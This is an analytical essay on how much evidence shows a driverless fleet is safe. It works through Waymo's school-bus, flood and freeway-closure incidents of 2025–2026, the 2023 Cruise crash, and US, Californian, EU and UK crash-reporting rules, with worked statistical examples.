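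These estimates depend on how engineers sort the events. If one engineer groups all cut-ins together and another separates those by vans, buses and motorcycles, the second will have more kinds that occurred only once and so a higher estimate. The calculation also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it does not apply to a new city. And it gives every new kind of event the same weight, whether it is a sofa in the road or a child running out from behind a bus.

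### When repairing known cases is not enough

The Good–Turing estimate applies only to the next event. How quickly the unknown risk shrinks over time depends on how the remaining risk is distributed among kinds of event. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that if the remaining risk is spread over a very large number of very rare kinds, a "heavy tail", then repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make the cars safe enough.

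In an invented example of how this could happen, surprises fall into four groups that are equally common overall, but the groups made up of rarer kinds contain many more kinds. Engineers perfectly fix every kind of surprise the fleet meets, and no fix helps with any other kind.

| Average miles between events of each kind | Number of kinds | Surprises per million miles at first | After 1 million miles of repairs | After 10 million | After 100 million |
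|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 million | 100 | 100 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 37 | 0 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| Total | 11,110 | 400 | 226 | 127 | 37 |

Repairs made during the first million miles lower the rate of surprises by 174 per million miles, and those made over the next nine million lower it by only another 99. After 100 million miles, engineers have made more than 7,000 repairs, and the rate is still 9 per cent of its original level. That share would be larger if the table had more rows for still rarer groups. If only the ten kinds in the top row existed, a million miles would have been enough.

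In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares the problem to judging a lottery from a sample of tickets. The sample will probably miss the grand prize, the result people care about most. Severe crashes are similarly rare and important.

Koopman's argument is conditional, and it looks stronger in the table because each repair there is assumed to help with only one kind of event. A car that learns to brake earlier for vans may also do better with buses and cyclists. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is good evidence that unfamiliar events have not kept that rate near the human level, but a few very rare kinds of event could still account for most of the risk of death.

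Koopman proposes making cars that can detect an unfamiliar situation and stay safe while they work out what to do. A company can test this by removing one kind of event, such as every recording of a mattress in the road, from the data it uses to develop the software, then checking whether the car slows down when it encounters a mattress. Developers can only run this test with events they have thought of.

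## Three cases in which limits were tightened after incidents

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars handled stopped school buses, flooded roads and freeway roadworks badly, although any engineer could have listed these hazards in advance. Hardly any of the failures were crashes, so the company's crash record gave little warning of them. All three problems came back after Waymo responded to them. It had repaired its school-bus software without restricting the cars, restricted the cars near floods before it had a repair, and done both on freeways.

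### School buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm while children get on or off, and Texas law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software. An older feature keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Testing either part alone would probably not have revealed the fault.

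On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then carried on too soon. The company later identified this as the first known event caused by the fault. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front and down the other side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA listed only that report, but thought it very likely that there had been other such events because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

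Waymo's engineers had also noticed that cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and they found the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet had driven about 16 million miles since the first known event. Police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, and there had been no collisions.

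The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. It wanted a repair, and it also asked Waymo to stop operating when children travel to and from school. On 24 November, the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told Reuters that Waymo had refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. In late January, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Austin was still asking and that Atlanta's schools had made the same request.

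Four hours a day on 180 school days is about 8 per cent of the year's hours, and probably a larger share of the rides. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is relevant because human drivers would take over many of the trips. But there were narrower options, such as avoiding streets with scheduled bus stops for a few minutes around each pick-up.

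Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after it had finished updating the cars, so the recall did not change how they drove. By the district's count, at least five of the first 19 incidents came after Waymo said it had issued an update, although some of those cars may not have received it yet. By late January the Austin total was 23, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

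One of the January incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

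The November update was meant to keep the software from moving off for the wrong reason, so it could not help when a person told the car that there was no active school bus. The restriction that the district wanted would have prevented this incident too, because it would have kept the car off the road at 7:55 on a school morning. Unlike a repair, a restriction also works against causes of failure that engineers have not found.

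On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the repair had been adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as writing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not published the total.

Whether "a majority" of incidents after the update means the repair failed depends heavily on the period NHTSA counted. About eight school weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, and about 35 more passed before the query opened. If NHTSA counted incidents over all of that time, about 81 per cent would fall after the update even if the repair did nothing, and slightly more than half would if it cut the weekly rate by three-quarters. But if the count stopped at the end of January 2026, the two periods would be about equally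 long, and a majority after the update would mean that the weekly rate had not fallen. Because the fleet was growing, the rate per mile would have fallen further than the weekly rate.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is meaningful evidence of improvement. The 12 citations linked to the original fault came within about seven weeks, and at that rate Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and its reply. However, some violations may have gone uncited, because a citation requires someone to report the car and the police to act. The event that Waymo lists as the first did not lead to a citation.

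NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. The cars may have kept passing buses through the winter and improved in the spring because of later changes. In that case the recall repair was inadequate, but the fleet now behaves much better than the total suggests.

The number of vehicles differs between documents. NHTSA estimated 2,000 in October 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 in December, and the 2026 recall query covers 2,895. Waymo counted every car that could operate without a driver and had the affected software. It may since have retired some of them, which would explain the lower figure in the recall query. None of these figures counts failures. Waymo put the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent because they all ran the same software, though most had probably never passed a school bus illegally.

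### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

The car's sensors had worked, but the software did not stop the car. The company said the defect affected higher-speed roads, where a car might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

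Waymo restricted the fleet the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to stop the cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, the safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of the automated driving system. As of the 6 May report, the restriction was the only remedy, and Waymo was still working on a permanent one.

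One event is far too few to estimate how often a fleet drives into floods, but it justified a restriction because every car with that software would probably have responded similarly to such water, and the next car might have had passengers. With a defect like this, the company needs to know how often its cars will encounter floods, and it can learn that from weather records without waiting for more cars to fail.

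The April restriction was not enough, and in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restriction targeted faster roads, so it may have left the cars free to drive on slower streets that flooded. It also depended on predicting floods, which can be hard street by street.

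FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area on 20 April. If the warnings were issued before the car reached the water, a rule that parked the fleet during such warnings would have saved the car.

Suppose a city has dangerous flooding on 10 days a year, and forecasters issue warnings on 40 days, including nine of those 10. A company that parks its cars on all 40 days loses 11 per cent of its service and still has cars on the road during the one flood without a warning. Parking them at a lower threshold would avoid more floods but lose more service. Parking cars can't eliminate the risk, so the company also needs cars that stop before entering floodwater.

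### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened its driverless freeway service to the public on 12 November 2025 in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its engineers had foreseen the main difficulty. Before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's software directors, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and that collisions there are more severe (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

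Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. They had driven past ramp closure signs, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them.

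On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. Better information about closures, added after the Phoenix events, had evidently not kept them out. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS that his car sped up through a construction zone and that police chased it.

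The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the underlying causes. The safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided a week later to recall 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June, the cars began to receive new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure.

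According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the withdrawal and nine days after the update began. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives the start as 29 July, in Phoenix. Both dates could be right if Waymo first sent the cars out without paying passengers, but Waymo's report is the better source for when the restriction began to lift.

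The incursions resumed in the autumn. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, AutoSpies' summary of a later recall filing. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

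In May, Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways the day after the incidents. It appears to have acted more slowly in November, since there were three further incidents on the 9th. On 11 November the California DMV used its power to impose targeted restrictions and barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department said the latest incidents had come despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

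The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. AutoSpies lists them as 26E086 and 26E087, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the repair when it announced the recall.

Recall 26E087 concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. As with the school buses, the car stopped correctly, but its software then moved it off when it should have waited.

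The two freeway withdrawals achieved their purpose of keeping Waymo's cars away from road crews, and Waymo didn't need to understand the fault first. But withdrawals also have drawbacks. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) relays Koopman's view that airport trips would suffer most, and many of those passengers will presumably take a human-driven taxi on the freeway instead. Because there were no collisions in the closed lanes, nobody can calculate how many injuries withdrawing the cars prevented, so the case for doing it rests on the harm a car moving at speed could do to a road crew.

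The repairs were less successful. Waymo changed how its cars handled ramp signs after Phoenix, and how they recognized and prioritized construction zones after the Bay Area incidents, but cars were in closed lanes again by October. The June software may not have done what it was designed to do, or road crews may close lanes in more ways than Waymo had planned for. If the variety of closures is the problem, Koopman's heavy-tail argument applies, and fixing layouts one by one could take a very long time.

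### How many quiet miles would show that a repair worked

Suppose Waymo wanted to show from freeway driving alone that its June repair had cut the rate of incursions tenfold. Let N be the number of driverless freeway miles in which the 13 spring incidents occurred. The old rate was 13/N per mile, so the target is 1.3/N. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the new rate is below the target takes

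3 ÷ (1.3/N) ≈ 2.3N miles without an incident.

If the fleet drove its first N miles in the six months from the launch to 18 May, it would take about 14 months to drive 2.3N miles at the same pace. Waymo could not have collected those miles during the withdrawal, because the relevant incidents happen when nobody is in the driver's seat. Its decision to return after 37 days must have relied almost entirely on tests and engineering judgement.

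Even 2.3N is a little low, because it is calculated as if the old rate were known exactly. With only thirteen incidents, the true rate could have been noticeably lower, and allowing for this raises the requirement to about 2.6N. The test is also hard to pass, since even a fleet whose incident rate had been cut a hundredfold would have only a 74 per cent chance of driving 2.3N miles without an incident.

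The larger problem is that the 13 incidents were not independent. They happened on three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Because the cars shared the same software, the number of incidents in a night depended largely on how many of them reached a closure that it misread. If each day's incidents happened at a single closure, the record contains three separate failures and not 13. Fewer failures in the old record mean that more quiet miles are needed to show an improvement:

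| Claim about the repair | Event-free miles if 13 incidents were independent | Event-free miles if there were 3 independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Some reduction | 0.23N | 1N |
| Rate at least halved | 0.46N | 2N |
| Rate cut at least tenfold | 2.3N | 10N |

The old rate is also much less certain with only three failures. Allowing for that raises the last figure from 10N to about 17N, which would take almost nine years at the old pace.

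The summer of 2026 shows how misleading it could be to count incidents instead of the days on which they happened. Waymo's list of later incidents begins on 1 October. If there were none between the return on 25 June and that date, the fleet had gone 98 days without one. At the old daily rate, the expected number of incidents was 6.8, and the chance of having none was about 1 in 900. An analyst might well have declared the repair a success, but eleven incidents followed in the next six weeks. The expected number of days with an incident was only 1.6, and the chance of having none was 21 per cent.

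Nobody outside Waymo can do these calculations properly, because the company does not publish N and its public safety data leave out freeways. A California State Assembly paper says Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles in the state since 2023, but that figure covers all roads, so it is of little use here. The value of 2.3N would be 2.3 million miles if N was 1 million, and 23 million if N was 10 million.

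Comparing incidents per day gives a rough check on the June repair. There were 13 incidents in the 187 days from the launch to 18 May, and 11 in the 137 days from the return to 9 November, so the daily rate rose by about 15 per cent. If daily freeway mileage had doubled, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 42 per cent. A tenfold fall would have required daily freeway mileage to grow more than elevenfold, which seems unlikely, so the repair probably achieved much less than that. Outsiders can't tell whether it made a moderate difference or none. The two counts may not be fully comparable, because Waymo mentioned "other events" in its June report that are not among the 13.

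### The evidence needed to reopen

The DMV has said that before Waymo's cars can return to California's freeways, the company must provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The department has not announced a required number of miles or a maximum failure rate.

Driving on open freeway does not test for this fault, so it would be better to count the different closures that the cars have passed, ideally in several cities and with different arrangements of cones, signs and lorries. By the rule of three, 300 closures without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 100. That is not enough for a fleet that meets 20 closures a night, because it could still enter one every five nights. Three thousand closures without a failure would support a rate below 1 in 1,000, or less than one failure every 50 nights.

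Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained safety drivers, so it can collect some of this evidence during the ban. If ten test cars each passed three different closures a night, reaching 3,000 would take 100 nights. A closure that several cars pass should count only once. If a safety driver steers away from the cones, the closure has to count as a failure unless a replay shows that the software would have avoided them on its own.

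Before any of that, engineers should run the new software on every recorded incursion and variations of each. The supervised drives should then include kinds of closure that the engineers did not use to write the fix.

Waymo could then reopen a few freeways in one city, at hours when no roadworks are planned, and add night-time driving later. Before the cars return, it should decide what would make it withdraw them again. A rule that closed all freeways after a single incursion, and kept them closed until a repair was ready, would have prevented 12 of the 13 incidents in the spring and could have prevented up to 10 of the 11 in the autumn. A rule this strict would sometimes take a good fleet off the road, but that is reasonable in the first months after a repair that has already failed once.

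Quicker alerts between cars would also help. If the five cars on 19 April all entered the same closure, and the seven on 18 May also shared one, a message from the first car each day could have kept the others away. That might have prevented as many as 10 of the 13 incidents, provided the cars arrived far enough apart and the first car, or someone watching it, detected the mistake.

Setting limits for driving near school buses requires evidence about Waymo's remote staff as well as its software. Waymo could show the staff recorded scenes with and without active stop signals and measure how often they misjudge whether the signals are active. If they made no mistakes on 3,000 scenes with active signals, that would support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for such scenes. Waymo could also require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each agent were wrong once in 100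 times, independently of the other, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times, but a dark or blurred image might easily mislead them both.

Ordinary driving provides almost no evidence about floods, because a fleet may go for months without meeting deep water. The company has to test on a track, at 40 miles per hour and above, with different depths of water and in the dark. Thirty successful stops would show only that the failure rate is probably below 10 per cent, so it would make sense to keep the weather restrictions after the software repair.

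## What fleets must report and what the reports leave out

Regulators in the United States hear quickly about crashes, but they hear much less about how far fleets drive or about failures that hurt nobody. Most of what they hear comes from the companies. For example, Waymo did not have to file a federal crash report when one of its cars drove past a stopped school bus or into a closed freeway lane without hitting anything.

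### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued its first Standing General Order on automated driving in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies NHTSA names. In May 2026 there were 106 of these, including carmakers, software developers and fleet operators.

A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had switched itself off just before impact. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

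A company must report a driverless car's crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report a lesser crash by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. The deadline runs from when the company hears of an alleged crash, even from a news story it hasn't checked. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

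The same order covers driver-assistance systems, which need a human to watch the road at all times, but their makers report only the more serious crashes.

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often did not follow up for several days, and that most companies contacted it directly about noteworthy crashes anyway. The 2025 amendment also ended monthly filings from companies with nothing to report, duplicate reports of one crash by several companies, and reports of the most minor crashes in which someone else hit the automated car. NHTSA expects the yearly paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

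The last of these changes makes it risky to compare reported crashes from before and after June 2025. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a year. Its cars strike something in 30 and are hit by someone else in 70, and 40 of those 70 involve no injury and damage below $1,000. The company reported all 100 under the old rules but reports only 60 under the new ones. Its reported crashes fall by 40 per cent, and the share in which its own cars did the striking rises from 30 to 50 per cent, even though the driving hasn't changed.

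The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the information, and in May 2026 it applied to reinstate an earlier three-year approval. Companies were still filing reports in September. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and the law firm Sidley found that proposal still on the government's regulatory agenda.

### Missing miles and missing events

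The California State Assembly counted 927 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA in the year to June 2026. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These numbers mainly show where the cars drive. They can't show which state or company has the safest fleet, because NHTSA does not collect mileage.

Tesla's early robotaxi record shows why a crash count is hard to interpret without mileage. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) took its total from the federal data. Those 14 crashes would be 28 per million miles if the cars had driven half a million miles by then, but 7 per million if they had driven two million.

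In 2026, NHTSA considered adding mileage to its reporting requirements and declined. Its response to 14 public comments, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and not a way to produce comparison scorecards. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. This is reasonable when a single incident reveals a defect, as one on a flooded road did for Waymo, but it works less well when safety deteriorates gradually. If a fleet's crashes rise from 20 a month to 30 while its mileage grows by half, its crash rate hasn't changed. If its mileage and underlying risk stayed the same, the chance of 30 or more crashes in a month would be only about 2 per cent, so NHTSA should ask the company what caused the increase. Without the mileage, the agency can't tell these two cases apart.

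The agency also declined to collect near misses because of the extra work for companies. It relies instead on complaints, police reports and the media, which do reveal serious problems. In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA warned developers that driverless cars had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

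But complaints and videos can't show how often something happens. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists the petitioner's evidence as three links to video footage. The fleet had about 1,000 cars. Tesla could presumably use its own records of speed and position to determine how often they speed in these zones.

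### What companies can keep from the public

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items in a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written narrative of what happened. Anyone setting operating limits would want all three. Outsiders need the software version to see whether crashes rose after an update, and the ODD entry to tell whether the car was driving somewhere it wasn't designed for.

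NHTSA receives the full report, but it cannot pass confidential items to state governments. A state regulator that wants them has to get them from the company.

Tesla redacted the narratives of its robotaxi crashes until May 2026. The unredacted narratives showed that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and another hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Without the narratives, anyone counting Tesla's crashes would probably have blamed the automated driving system (ADS) for both. But the obvious remedy for these two is to restrict remote driving, and new driving software might not have prevented either.

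Tesla has since left at least some robotaxi narratives visible. In a September 2026 report copied by The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi drove over a pothole near a Dallas work zone at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. But Tesla still withholds other information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company redacted why two cars with driver assistance engaged were standing still in live traffic lanes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about the Cybercab in November 2026, but the public version contained no information.

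### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began its usual response of pulling over while she was still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

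A regulator who saw only the first part would conclude that the car hit someone another driver had knocked into its path, as many human drivers would have. The next few seconds showed that the car couldn't detect a person beneath it. Every Cruise car with that software had the same fault, so those seconds justified taking the fleet off the road.

Cruise staff met California DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown them a video ending at the first stop. It said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full recording only on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

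Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the full video at their meetings with regulators, but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud and left officials to notice it for themselves, although it was the most important fact about the crash and more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The lawyers did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators. They blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards the regulators.

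Its first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The current rules could still allow a similar omission. When companies learn more about a crash, the items they must update include the car's movement before it, but not after. A company would have to describe such dragging in the narrative, one of the three items it can ask to keep from the public.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped driverless operation nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven only about 5 million driverless miles, so even a record without crashes before the collision would have been weak evidence that the fault did not exist.

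Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in late 2024.

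The problem in the Cruise case could affect every kind of field evidence. Crash rates, near-miss counts and replayed recordings all come from data the operator holds, and a regulator has few ways to notice what is missing.

### California's rules of April 2026

Two months before the crash, the DMV wanted fewer Cruise cars on the road after some had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine. Its rules at the time allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve the fleet. Under the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can impose targeted restrictions, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways that November.

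The new rules also require companies to report more. Previously, companies with a commercial deployment permit did not have to send crash reports to the DMV. Now they must send them in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. In place of disengagements, companies report total miles, failures of the driving system, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must state whether the car blocked emergency crews or rail tracks, and whether several of their cars got stuck at once, which can reveal a fault the whole fleet shares.

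During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. But under the new rules, a car that waits ten minutes at a dark traffic light and then continues on its own does not count as immobilized. A company's cars could therefore block streets all evening and the company would have few events to report. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority proposed that its permit scheme count all stops over two minutes, which would include these waits.

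Hard braking is also precisely defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. In the invented example of the van that cut in, the driverless car braked at 8 m/s² for a full second, so it would qualify on such a road. But the California State Assembly notes that companies have to report these events only for vehicles with testing permits. A company therefore stops reporting this warning sign at about the time it starts to carry paying passengers and its mileage grows fastest.

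Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can then request video and records of the car's speed, braking and steering. It can also send companies what Covington calls "Preliminary Information Notices", which require them to explain traffic violations or risky behaviour.

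The notices carry no set penalty. Koopman argues in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that this matters less than it seems, because a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company and keeping count of its violations may be enough to motivate it. That count would have to be complete, but the officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, and the police do not have to send the DMV a copy. The regulator again relies on the company to report its own failures. Automatically sending the DMV a copy would be an inexpensive improvement.

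### Reporting in Europe and under the UN rules

American companies certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA usually starts examining a system's behaviour after the system is on the road. In Europe an authority approves a new type of vehicle before sale, then uses reports from the road to help decide whether that approval was right.

The UN's forum on vehicle regulations developed a "multi-pillar" method for assessing automated vehicles. An authority audits the developer's safety management and safety case, then considers simulations, track tests and drives on public roads. The last pillar, in-service monitoring and reporting, continues after release and is meant to check the earlier conclusions and supply new scenarios for everyone's tests. In January 2026 the US government invited comments on a draft global regulation, according to PolicyRisk's *UN Seeks Comments on Worldwide Safety Rules for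 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The UN forum was due to vote on the draft that June.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 has applied a similar approach to fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers report crashes and other events, such as a vehicle leaving its operational design domain (ODD) or failing to reach a safe stop. Every year they also report totals relative to hours or distance driven. These requirements would answer two of the main objections to the American order. However, the regulation originally limited each vehicle type to 1,500 units a year, so it has had little testing on fleets the size of Waymo's.

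Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to monitor and publicly report on how authorised vehicles perform. The government has aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and the detailed reporting duties depend on further regulations. Two parts of the Act are relevant to the Cruise case. A company can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for independent inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

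| Rules | Events | Deadline | Exposure data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, serious crashes | Death, hospital visit, airbag, towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | None | Monthly, with redactions |
| US order, other driverless crashes | Damage over $1,000, or less if the car struck something or was alone | 15th of next month | None | Monthly, with redactions |
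| California | Crashes, immobilizations, system failures, police notices; hard braking in testing | Periodic; notices within 72 or 24 hours | Total miles | DMV posts crash reports |
| European Union | Crashes and other safety-related events | Serious crashes at once, faults needing repair within a month, the rest yearly | Hours or distance | Reports go to authorities |
| Britain | Depends on further regulations | Depends on further regulations | Depends on further regulations | Ministers publish reports on performance |

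### How a careful company can look worse

Companies can report only what they know about. Suppose company A's cars have 6 minor contacts per million miles, and it detects all of them. Company B's cars have 10, but it detects only half. B reports 5 per million miles and appears safer than A, although its cars have two-thirds more contacts. An official who tightened limits on the company with the higher reported rate would punish the safer fleet and give other companies a reason not to improve their detection.

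Deaths and airbag deployments are hard to miss, so this distortion is small for them. It grows as events become milder and is worst for near misses, which each company's software identifies by its own criteria. Near-miss counts are therefore much better for tracking one fleet over time under a fixed definition than for ranking companies.

The federal definition of a crash also includes cases in which an automated car touched nothing but allegedly contributed to a collision between others. Police databases leave out vehicles that made no contact, so comparing the federal total directly with human crash statistics would be biased against driverless cars. NHTSA also warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies have sometimes reported the same crash.

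Totals rise with the size of the fleet as well, as Waymo's did in Los Angeles in 2025 while its crash rate was falling.

Companies can put their crash totals in context by publishing mileage, but they choose whether to publish it and which miles to include. Even Waymo, which publishes far more than its competitors, leaves freeways out of its comparison. A company with a poor record has an incentive to publish less, so the fleets with public crash rates are probably not typical.

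### Remedies, and the case against them

One remedy is better research practice. In January 2024, experts from universities, insurers and the industry began work on the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which contains fifteen recommendations on the validity, transparency and interpretation of comparisons. Readers can use it to check whether a study counted the same outcomes for people and machines, on similar roads, and whether its authors disclosed their data and interests. Following it would have prevented many bad comparisons between raw federal counts and police statistics. But the checklist is voluntary, and researchers who follow it still can't calculate a crash rate for a company that doesn't disclose its mileage.

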